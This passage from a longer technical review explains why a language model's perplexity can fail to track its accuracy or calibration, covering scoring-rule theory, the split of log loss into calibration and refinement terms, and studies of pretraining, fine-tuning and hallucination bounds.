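A single perplexity figure also cannot show which abilities a model has lost. Pruning with Wanda preserved about 70% of the original classification score but only 35% of the numerical score. Part of this gap comes from guessing, which earns points in classification but hardly any when the answer is a number.

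GPTQ adjusts the compressed parameters using a sample of text, which in this comparison came from Wikipedia. Ye and colleagues suggest that using Wikipedia text may protect general language ability better than it protects multi-step calculation. When they used financial task examples instead, GPTQ regained 3.0 of the 5.5 points it had lost on numerical tasks. This result fits their explanation but does not prove it, and they point out that the financial sample differed from Wikipedia in format as well as subject.

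### Longer pretraining and fine-tuning

A base model with a lower perplexity does not always become a better model after further training, or fine-tuning.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving until its training ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the final checkpoint did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens. It was only about as good as a checkpoint trained on half as much text. The team did not see this effect in a version with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

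Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which can damage abilities it gained in pretraining. Springer and colleagues argue that the same amount of change does more damage to a model that was pretrained for longer. To test this, they trained small models on different amounts of text and then added random noise to the parameters. More pretraining always lowered perplexity before the noise was added, but afterward perplexity fell and then rose with more pretraining. The rise began earlier when they added more noise.

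The learning rate may be part of the cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured sharpness, or how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate decayed. The damage from fine-tuning increased at the same point.

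If learning rate decay is the cause, models trained without it should be easier to fine-tune. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained such models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their held-out loss was 0.071 and 0.127 higher than that of the best models trained with decay, so their perplexity was about 7% and 14% higher. But after fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on average across three benchmarks.

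These gains are small, especially for the smaller model, and Rofin and colleagues say they cannot establish cause and effect. The final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because it decayed to zero in every run of the noise experiment and the models trained on more text were still more fragile. But the results show that the sudden drop in loss at the end of a training run can overstate how much better the fine-tuned model will be.

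Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on artificial text produced by known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Even among models that had practically reached the minimum, the larger ones and those trained for longer did better on other tasks, as did those whose loss rose less when their weights were changed slightly. Longer training helped here but hurt OLMo-1B, so there is no simple rule about when to stop. Equal loss therefore does not guarantee equal ability, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how often this matters for models of real language, which may be much further from their minimum loss.

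### When the link holds

Loss predicts ability best when the models have trained on similar data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models with the same training data and the same loss had the same abilities, even when they differed in size, design, training settings and tokenizer. Lourie's team relies on this finding to compare model designs by loss alone, but expects research on training data to need other methods.

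To be compared, the models also need to predict the same evaluation text, and it helps if that text resembles the task of interest. Loss on program code was a poor basis for comparing models on story endings. A developer who cares about arithmetic in financial reports would learn more from the loss on worked answers to such arithmetic problems than from the loss on Wikipedia, though even that loss would not measure the probability the model assigns to competing wrong answers.

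Finally, researchers should compare base models with base models. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) pretrained 27 very small models with perplexities from 89 to 384. When they ranked the models by how well they predicted the text of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means an identical order). After fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks, all the models scored between 50.0 and 53.1, with little relation to their original perplexity. Five models with no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after the same fine-tuning, so for models this small, the fine-tuned scores evidently could not measure the quality of pretraining.

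Reinforcement learning creates the opposite problem, since it can add abilities while the base model's loss stays the same.

Even among base models trained on similar data and evaluated on the same text, scores on individual tasks can follow a different pattern from the average. Lourie, Hu and Cho advise researchers to plot each task's scores against the loss in their own experiments before using one to predict the other.

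## Why would training on log loss produce calibration at all?

Pretraining lowers log loss by raising the probability of the token that came next, without any separate check on calibration. Yet base models are often well calibrated, both on text and on answers to questions. One reason is that the true probabilities give the lowest expected log loss. Real models never reach that minimum, but a model that is regularly too confident or too cautious could usually lower its loss by correcting the error.

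### Proper scoring rules

Suppose that an event has a true probability of q and a model gives it a probability of p. The loss is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, so the expected loss is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The derivative of this expression is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected loss therefore falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. The table shows this for an event with a true probability of 70%, along with two other ways of scoring the same prediction.

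| Stated probability | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.632 | 0.220 | 0.460 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| 80% | 0.639 | 0.220 | 0.380 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.304 |

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other probability does worse. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) cites a 1952 paper by Good for log loss. Absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, is not proper. If an outcome is more likely than not, the expected score keeps improving as the stated probability rises to 100%, so a model trained on absolute error would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

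The same reasoning applies to a whole vocabulary. Expected loss is lowest when the model gives each token a probability equal to the frequency with which it follows the context, and those probabilities are calibrated.

This doesn't explain why real models are calibrated, because none predicts text perfectly. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that training searches a limited family of models and finds only an approximate minimum. Whether a model that hasn't reached the minimum is calibrated depends on where its remaining loss comes from.

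### Splitting the log loss

Take all the predictions for which a model stated the same probability s, and let c be the share of them that came true. Their average loss is −c ln s − (1 − c) ln(1 − s). If the model had stated c instead, the average loss would have been

$$H(c) = -c\ln c-(1-c)\ln(1-c)$$

which is the entropy of an event with probability c. The difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

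$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,s) = c\ln\frac{c}{s}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-s}$$

It is zero when s equals c and positive otherwise. Averaging over all predictions, with S for the stated probability and C for the observed frequency at that probability, gives

$$\text{log loss} = \underbrace{E[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,S)]}_{\text{calibration term}}+\underbrace{E[H(C)]}_{\text{refinement term}}$$

Log loss is not very sensitive to moderate miscalibration. In the earlier example with 100 yes-or-no questions, the model was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.04, but the calibration term was only 0.0126 of the 0.5974 nats of log loss, or about 2%. The refinement term made up the other 0.5848 nats.

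The refinement term also has two parts, because questions with the same stated probability can have different true probabilities. Let Q be the true probability given everything in the question. If the model states C for a question, the expected loss is H(Q) + KL(Q‖C), by the same algebra as before. Among questions with the same stated probability, Q averages to C, so the average of these losses is H(C). The refinement term is therefore

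$$E[H(C)] = \underbrace{E[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,C)]}_{\text{avoidable loss}}+\underbrace{E[H(Q)]}_{\text{inherent entropy}}$$

| Part of the log loss | Symbol | Cause | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | E[KL(C‖S)] | Stated probabilities that do not match frequencies | Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency |
| Avoidable loss | E[KL(Q‖C)] | The same probability for questions with different true probabilities | Telling more of those questions apart |
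| Inherent entropy | E[H(Q)] | Uncertainty that remains given everything in the question | Adding information to the question |

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with a large avoidable loss. The true probability is 90% in half of the cases and 10% in the other half. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happen. Its log loss is 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is inherent entropy and 0.368 is avoidable. Adjusting the 50% cannot remove the avoidable part, because the model gives the same output in both kinds of case.

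Meteorologists derived the first version of this decomposition for the Brier score in the 1960s, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended it to proper scores in general. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) interpret the calibration term as the most that relabelling the model's outputs could reduce the loss. Researchers can therefore estimate this term by fitting such a relabelling and measuring how far the loss falls.

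The other two parts are much harder to separate for real text. A long context rarely occurs twice, so nobody can observe the true probabilities of what follows it. Scaling laws can only roughly estimate the inherent entropy of text, which is the lowest average loss any model could reach.

Training lowers the sum of the three parts, so the calibration term can grow while the total falls, as in the two-model example in the next section.

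### The local-optimality argument

In the example with 100 answers, those given at 80% were right only 70% of the time. Changing every 80% to 70% would lower their average loss by 0.028 nats. This change takes no extra knowledge about any of the questions, so the model can easily learn it during training.

Błasiok and colleagues start by showing that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its expected loss. Replacing a miscalibrated model's stated probabilities with the observed frequencies lowers the loss, but in a calibrated model each stated probability is already the best one for the predictions that share it.

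The condition is local because it compares a model only with relabelled versions of itself. The model that always assigns a probability of 50% meets the condition, even though a better model could have less than half its loss.

A neural network can't carry out every imaginable relabelling, such as one that moves 80.1% up and 80.2% down. The main theorem therefore allows only smooth adjustments. For log loss, these act on the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the raw score that a network converts into a probability. An adjustment can move the logit by at most 4 in either direction, and the size of the move can't change faster than the logit itself. If G is the most that any such adjustment could take off the expected log loss, then

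$$2\varepsilon^2 \le G \le 4\varepsilon$$

where ε is a smooth calibration error. To calculate it, take a function of the logit that stays between −1 and 1 and changes at most a quarter as fast as the logit. Multiply it by the outcome minus the stated probability, and average over all cases. The largest average that any such function can produce, ignoring its sign, is ε. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

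For example, if no smooth adjustment could lower the loss by more than 0.005 nats, ε is at most 0.05. Guaranteeing that ε is at most 0.01 would require a possible reduction of no more than 0.0002 nats.

The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes and the expected loss over all cases, rather than the loss on the training examples. Using expected loss is fairly realistic for language models that see most of their training text only once. But the theorem does not show that training produces a model with a small G. Błasiok and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect this. A network needs just a few extra layers to make a smooth adjustment, so developers would probably have added them if doing so improved the loss. The training algorithm might also find the adjustment without extra layers, though they call this speculative.

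Logistic regression, a simple older method, shows what can happen when a model can't make the adjustment. Its logit must be a straight-line function of the input. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, half of the cases are "no", with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are "yes", with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of "yes" is 0 for inputs below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can't reproduce these steps because its predictions follow a gradual S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest log loss gives about 80% to inputs just below 1, where the true probability is 50%. Logistic regression could predict 50% for every input and be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss would be higher, so minimising a proper loss makes calibration worse in this case.

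Calibration can also fail when a model fits its training examples too closely. Researchers trained an earlier generation of image classifiers on small datasets until the classifiers made almost no errors on the training images. High confidence then lowered the training loss but was often unjustified on new images. Language model developers generally watch the held-out loss and stop training before it rises.

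Even stopping at the lowest held-out loss doesn't guarantee calibration. When Berta and colleagues tracked an image classifier during training, the calibration and refinement terms of the loss reached their minimums at different times, and some calibration error remained when the total loss was lowest.

### Why calibrated models make false statements

Suppose the training text doesn't mention a certain person's birthday. If the model has to name a date, the best it can do is give each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a date drawn from them will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

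Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a general result about hallucinations (plausible false statements). They assume the training text contains no errors and ask whether a base model would still generate some.

Their method is to use the model as a classifier that sorts statements into true and false. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible false statements. The test consists half of true statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half of random false ones. They prove that

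$$\text{generation error rate} \ge 2\times\text{classification error rate}-\frac{\text{number of true statements}}{\text{number of false statements}}-\delta$$

For birthdays the fraction is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model assigns to all statements above the threshold with the share of the source text those statements make up.

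δ should be small, again because an easy adjustment would otherwise lower the loss. The adjustment multiplies the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by some factor, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to the factor has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller factor would lower the loss, and a flexible enough model should have learned to make that change. A well-trained base model therefore has a small δ, and it will generate errors wherever the training text gives no way to tell true statements from false ones.

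For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts some small corrections, which lower it to about 19%, minus δ, with a billion training examples.

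*Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can produce, true or not. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer version separates true statements from false ones, but it unrealistically assumes that the training text has no errors. Real text contains falsehoods that a model can repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher than their bound.

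The result doesn't make hallucinations inevitable for every system. A program that looked up answers in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong, but it would have a large δ because its output would not resemble the training text. A small δ also doesn't make a model good, because δ measures calibration at only one threshold. A model that gave every possible string the same probability would have a δ of zero.

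If a calibrated model invented a birthday, you could tell from its probabilities, because it would give each date a probability of only 1/365. Someone reading the answer sees only the date, but researchers with access to the probabilities can check whether low ones reliably indicate an invented answer.

### Evidence from questions and answers

The early evidence came mostly from multiple-choice questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and compared the probability the model assigned to each letter with how often that letter was correct. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved as models got larger and when the prompt included example questions with answers.

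The results depended heavily on the question format. With lettered options, each answer is a single token, so the next-token probability is also the probability of the answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

Open questions are a harder test. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, with up to 10,000 questions from each. For every question they did the following:

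1. They gave the model five examples and generated 50 answers.
2. They grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". For wordier answers and factual questions, another language model helped with this.
3. They took the most common answer as the model's prediction and its share of the 50 as the model's confidence.
4. They checked whether that answer was correct.

If 35 of the 50 answers were "Paris", for instance, the confidence was 70%. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a full sentence. On a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 on a smoothed version of ECE. This means their confidence was typically within about two or three percentage points of their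 accuracy.

More accurate base models were not better calibrated, and even some with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. This differs from the multiple-choice results, where calibration improved with size. A small model can be calibrated on hard questions if the level of agreement among its 50 answers matches its accuracy.

To explain the results, Nakkiran and colleagues extend the local-optimality argument from tokens to answers. Suppose a model's most common answer has a confidence of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its log loss by making every wording of that answer less probable. But it writes one token at a time, so it would have to start adjusting at the first token, before it had produced an answer. It can do this only if it can already predict which answers it is likely to give.

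They proved that a model is calibrated on its answers exactly when no such adjustment remains. Theory only partly supports the claim that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, so they tested it. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of a model's answers from a school mathematics question alone. When the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. The add-on predicted poorly mainly when the model reasoned step by step before answering, and calibration was poor in those cases too. Many post-trained models were also miscalibrated, usually from overconfidence.

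All these results depend on the questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but their models saw the possible answers before choosing one, which may have improved calibration. The open-question results cover only the most common answer, so the probabilities of less common answers could be wrong.

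### Calibration over the course of pretraining

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured calibration over the course of pretraining. They used checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models, from step 256 to the end of training at step 143,000. They tested each checkpoint on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia articles, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects.

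On ordinary text, accuracy and calibration both improved quickly at the start. ECE then stayed low for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising. This suggests that most of the later fall in log loss came from the refinement term, because the calibration term could not fall much further. If so, a falling perplexity curve is very little evidence about calibration for most of a training run.

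The change was larger on the Wikipedia task. Before step 1,000 the model almost never predicted the right token, however confident it was, but both accuracy and calibration improved greatly as training went on.

On MMLU, accuracy barely rose above guessing, but calibration improved for most of the run. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern across Pythia models of different sizes, where the larger models had lower confidence. A model that guesses among four options is well calibrated if it gives its choice a probability of about 25%.

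ECE on MMLU went up again at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest this could be a sign of overfitting, but Pythia has no later checkpoints to show whether the rise continued.

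## How can perplexity improve while calibration gets worse?

Suppose two models answer the same large set of yes-or-no questions. Model A gives each answer a 70% probability of being right, and 70% are right. Model B gives each answer a 97% probability, and 90% are right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence | 70% | 97% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.07 |
| Refinement term | 0.611 nats | 0.325 nats |
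| Calibration term | 0 | 0.053 nats |
| Log loss | 0.611 nats | 0.378 nats |
| Perplexity | 1.84 | 1.46 |

A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident, yet B has lower perplexity. Log loss is the sum of the refinement and calibration terms. B's greater accuracy lowers the refinement term by 0.286 nats, while its overconfidence raises the calibration term by only 0.053. If A and B were two checkpoints from one training run, the developer would see perplexity fall by 21% and could easily miss that calibration had worsened.

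B could be far more overconfident and still have the lower perplexity. The next table keeps B's accuracy at 90% and varies only its confidence.

| B's confidence | ECE | Calibration term | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 97% | 0.070 | 0.053 | 0.378 |
| 99% | 0.090 | 0.144 | 0.470 |
| 99.77% | 0.098 | 0.286 | 0.611 |
| 99.9% | 0.099 | 0.367 | 0.692 |

B loses its advantage only when its confidence reaches about 99.8%. At that point it is wrong more than 40 times as often as its confidence implies.

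### How much accuracy does extra confidence require?

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out this trade-off for any model that, like A and B, answers yes-or-no questions with a single level of confidence. If the first model's log loss is L, a second model with confidence c′ has the same loss when its accuracy is

$$a'=\frac{L+\ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c')-\ln c'}$$

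Plotting a′ against c′ gives an equal-perplexity curve. A model above the curve has a lower perplexity than the original model, and a model below it has a higher one. These are some points on the curve for model A:

| Confidence of the second model | Accuracy needed to match A's perplexity |
|---|---|
| 80% | 72.0% |
| 90% | 77.0% |
| 97% | 83.3% |
| 99% | 86.9% |
| 99.9% | 91.2% |

B is above the curve because its accuracy is 90% and it needs only 83.3%. But a model with 97% confidence and 80% accuracy would have a log loss of 0.726, so A would have the lower perplexity despite making 1.5 times as many mistakes. The required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence approaches certainty, because a model that is certain and wrong even once has an infinite loss.

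Selecting by perplexity can also favour a less accurate model when the more accurate one is underconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident has a log loss of 0.551. A model that is 80% confident can match that loss with an accuracy of only 76.3%. A developer who chose by perplexity would therefore replace the first model with an 80% confident model that was right 78% of the time, more than doubling the number of wrong answers.

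Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the model. If they use only its answers, choosing the model with the lower perplexity is a mistake. If they also act on its probabilities, a calibrated model with 70% accuracy may serve them better than one that is right 80% of the time but gives its answers 97% probability. Perfect recalibration also removes the conflict, at least in this simple setting, because log loss then depends only on accuracy and, for models that do better than chance, falls as accuracy rises.

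Real models vary their confidence from one question to the next, so their results may not fit any of these curves. Veličković and colleagues tested how often choosing a model by its perplexity leads to the wrong choice in practice. They trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to calculate the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Transformers have great difficulty applying this simple rule to strings longer than those they trained on.

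The team trained on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps, and tested each one on new strings of the same lengths and on 128-bit strings. On the shorter strings, perplexity predicted accuracy well, with a correlation of −0.94 between accuracy and log-perplexity. On the longer strings the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

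This is strong evidence that perplexity can fail badly when the test differs from the training data. But it comes from an artificial task, and the longer strings were eight times the maximum training length, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with ordinary text.

### Changes in confidence alone

Perplexity can also improve because a model has become better calibrated, with no gain in ability. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) modified trained language models so that each token passed through some of the layers twice, to find the layers where this helped most. Many of the modifications lowered perplexity only by making an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme, so the team compared them by their perplexity after temperature scaling, which largely removes such differences.

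The same possibility complicates a result from *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025). In two families of models, the loss on MMLU questions fell steadily with model size while accuracy stayed almost flat. In relative terms, the loss improved about 48 times as much as accuracy. The paper concludes that the models were learning to give wrong answers confidently, but growing overconfidence without better answers would normally raise the loss. We would expect the loss to fall with flat accuracy if the models were becoming less overconfident. Zhu and colleagues found that Pythia models did become less overconfident, and their accuracy on MMLU also stayed near chance.

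Perplexity may be a very weak predictor of accuracy in post-trained models. *EvoLM* (2025) compared the two across many such models and found correlations close to zero on several sets of reasoning tasks. It attributes this to miscalibration, which is plausible, but the correlations could also be near zero because the held-out text has little to do with the tasks.

### Refinement and calibration during training

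During training, the calibration term can start to rise while the refinement term is still falling. Berta and colleagues explain that this can happen when a network that already fits its training examples becomes overconfident but keeps getting better at telling new examples' categories apart.

The total held-out loss keeps falling as long as the refinement term falls faster than the calibration term rises, and it reaches its minimum when the two rates are equal. If refinement is still improving at that minimum, calibration must have started getting worse while the total loss was still falling. In that case, a developer who stops training at the lowest held-out loss gets a model that was better calibrated earlier in training, even though its refinement could still improve.

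Berta and colleagues also study a case simple enough to analyse exactly, in which a linear classifier predicts which of two overlapping bell-shaped clouds each point came from. The direction of the classifier's weights determines how well it separates the clouds, and therefore the refinement term. The size of the weights determines how confident its predictions are. For each direction, only one size gives perfect calibration, and training is not guaranteed to reach it.

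The experiments covered two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, on three datasets of small images. They also covered XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and two kinds of small neural network on 196 tabular datasets, but no language models. After recalibration, the loss was usually lower if training had stopped at the lowest estimated refinement term than if it had stopped at the lowest total loss, although the results were noisy on small datasets.

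*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier and more extreme version of this pattern, in which the loss itself gets worse while accuracy improves. The researchers trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Late in training, its log loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have given better probabilities but more mistakes. The paper also found that deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, even where they were more accurate.

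Language models can behave in a similar way when they see the same text many times. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.5 billion tokens, repeated 64 times. Eventually, the held-out loss began to rise, and so did the model's loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. But its loss on the wrong answers rose faster, so the model kept getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests that the model had become overconfident about some passages, but this comparison of losses did not measure calibration.

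Fine-tuning, which often repeats a small dataset, gives similar results. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to do household tasks in a text-based simulation. Validation loss usually reached its minimum within the first few passes through the data, while the success rate could keep improving until much later, with occasional sharp drops. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports cases where test perplexity rose rapidly while test accuracy held steady, and finds that calibration got worse too.

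Perplexity got worse in all of these language-model examples. They show that loss and accuracy don't always move together, but not that calibration gets worse while perplexity is still improving. Pretraining usually repeats its text much less, so the cause that Berta and colleagues describe should be weaker there. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) even found that calibration improved (ECE fell) during pretraining in small language models trained on artificial grammars.

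### How large is the calibration term in base models?

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) looked for miscalibration in 45 public base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 96 recent web texts, which gave roughly 90,000 token predictions per model. For each model, they used half of the texts to fit a correction to the probability of its most likely next token, then measured how much the correction lowered the loss on the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

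The correction never lowered the loss by more than 0.044%. More flexible corrections, which could adjust the whole next-token distribution, lowered it by less than 0.34%. By comparison, the calibration term makes up 14% of model B's loss. The first two percentages are lower bounds, because a better correction might have lowered the loss further. Still, they suggest that well-trained base models are much better calibrated on ordinary text than B is on its questions.

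In the Pythia models in this test, calibration on the most likely token seems to have got slightly worse as perplexity improved. From the 1.4-billion-parameter model to the 12-billion-parameter one, the loss fell from about 0.77 to 0.70 bits per byte, while the amount that the simple correction could recover rose from 0.00013 to 0.00031 bits per byte. This increase in miscalibration was only about 0.3% of the fall in loss. The flexible corrections also recovered a little more from the larger model, but the difference was within the margin of error.

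In the Qwen2.5 family, by contrast, calibration improved with size. The simple correction recovered 0.00017 bits per byte with 0.5 billion parameters but 0.00001 with 72 billion, and ECE fell by 0.76 percentage points. So base models with lower perplexity are not always worse calibrated on text. The larger risks come from parts of the text that contribute little to the average and from uses that differ from the held-out text.

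### Confident errors in long sequences

Perplexity is an average, so a serious error can disappear among thousands of correct predictions. Veličković and colleagues prove that this must happen for certain models that copy strings of bits. The model receives a string such as 01010, followed by a stop symbol, and has to reproduce it exactly. The theorem assumes that

- the model is a Transformer that writes one token at a time and encodes each token's position with numbers that stay within fixed limits
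- it always writes the most probable bit
- its probabilities never fall below some tiny positive value
- there is an infinite string whose beginning it can copy correctly at any length, with a confidence of at least c in every bit, where c is above 50%.

Then for any small number ε, every sufficiently long input length has a string that the model copies incorrectly, even though its log-perplexity on that string is below

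$$-\ln c+\varepsilon$$

If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, this bound can come as close to zero as we like.

The proof uses a result from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025). If two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their positions, such a Transformer gives nearly the same output probabilities for both. So if we flip one bit in a long string that the model copies correctly, the model still writes the original string and gets that bit wrong. Its loss on that bit is large but limited, so in a long enough string it adds as little as we like to the average loss.

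For example, suppose a model gives each bit of the original string a probability of 99.9%, and the flipped bit 0.1%. If the string has 100 bits, the average loss per bit on the altered copy is 0.070 nats. With 10,000 bits, it is 0.0017 nats, compared with 0.0010 for the correct copy. At that length, the perplexity is 1.0017 for the altered copy and 1.0010 for the correct one.

ECE over individual bits would not reveal the failure either. In the longer example, the model is 99.9% confident and gets 99.99% of the bits right, so it looks very slightly underconfident. The overconfidence appears only if we treat the whole string as one answer. The error is also hard to correct by further training, because the wrong bit has less influence on the average loss as the string gets longer.

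The assumptions cover many current models because they allow the widely used rotary position encoding. They exclude some designs, such as those with unbounded position encodings or attention that scales with the logarithm of the input length. No real model can copy arbitrarily long strings, and the theorem doesn't establish how long a string has to be before errors appear or how common the affected strings are. It also concerns perplexity computed while the model reads back its own output, whereas ordinary held-out perplexity is always computed with the real preceding text.

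Veličković and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on a small Transformer trained to copy, and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose language model with about 4 billion parameters. They compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed while the two strings' log-perplexities moved closer together. Gemma's results followed the same trend but were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early. So this failure occurs in a general-purpose model, at least on a deliberately chosen task.

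### Dilution by easy tokens

The same averaging matters in ordinary text, where the tokens that someone cares about may be only a small part. Suppose answers to questions make up 2% of the held-out tokens. Between two checkpoints, the loss on those tokens rises by 0.5 nats, while the loss on all the others falls by 0.02. The change in the average loss is

$$0.02\times0.5-0.98\times0.02=-0.0096$$

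The average loss falls by about 0.01 nats, so perplexity improves by about 1%. But a rise of 0.5 nats would, for example, reduce the probability of a correct token from 90% to about 55%.

Worse calibration alone could cause a rise of this size. If model B's confidence rose from 90% to 99.97% while it still answered 90% of questions correctly, its log loss on those answers would rise by 0.5 nats. If such answers made up 2% of the tokens in a held-out set, an average improvement of only a little over 0.01 nats on the other tokens would hide this rise and lower the overall average.

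Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, attribute the poor match between perplexity and performance on long-document tasks to this kind of averaging. Only a few key tokens depend on information far back in the text, and the average hides how well the model predicts them. The paper proposes LongPPL, which calculates perplexity from only the key tokens. This helps when the important tokens are easy to identify, but a low average over them can still hide overconfidence, as with model B.

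Other research on language models confirms that predictions don't improve for all tokens together. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested three models with contexts from about 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Longer contexts always lowered the average perplexity. In almost every comparison, doubling the context made more than 40% of the tokens easier to predict but made a smaller share harder.

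*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern during pretraining. The loss on an individual token in its context often drops during a fairly short part of training. The drops come at very different times for different tokens and average out to a smooth curve. These studies support the claim that the average hides large differences between tokens. They did not measure calibration, so the example of answers becoming overconfident while perplexity falls remains an illustration.

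### ECE and the calibration term can disagree

Part of the difficulty is deciding what "worse calibration" means. ECE adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so a gap of seven percentage points counts the same wherever it occurs. The calibration term in the log loss depends on the level of confidence as well. For a small gap d at an accuracy of c, it is approximately

$$\frac{d^2}{2c(1-c)}$$

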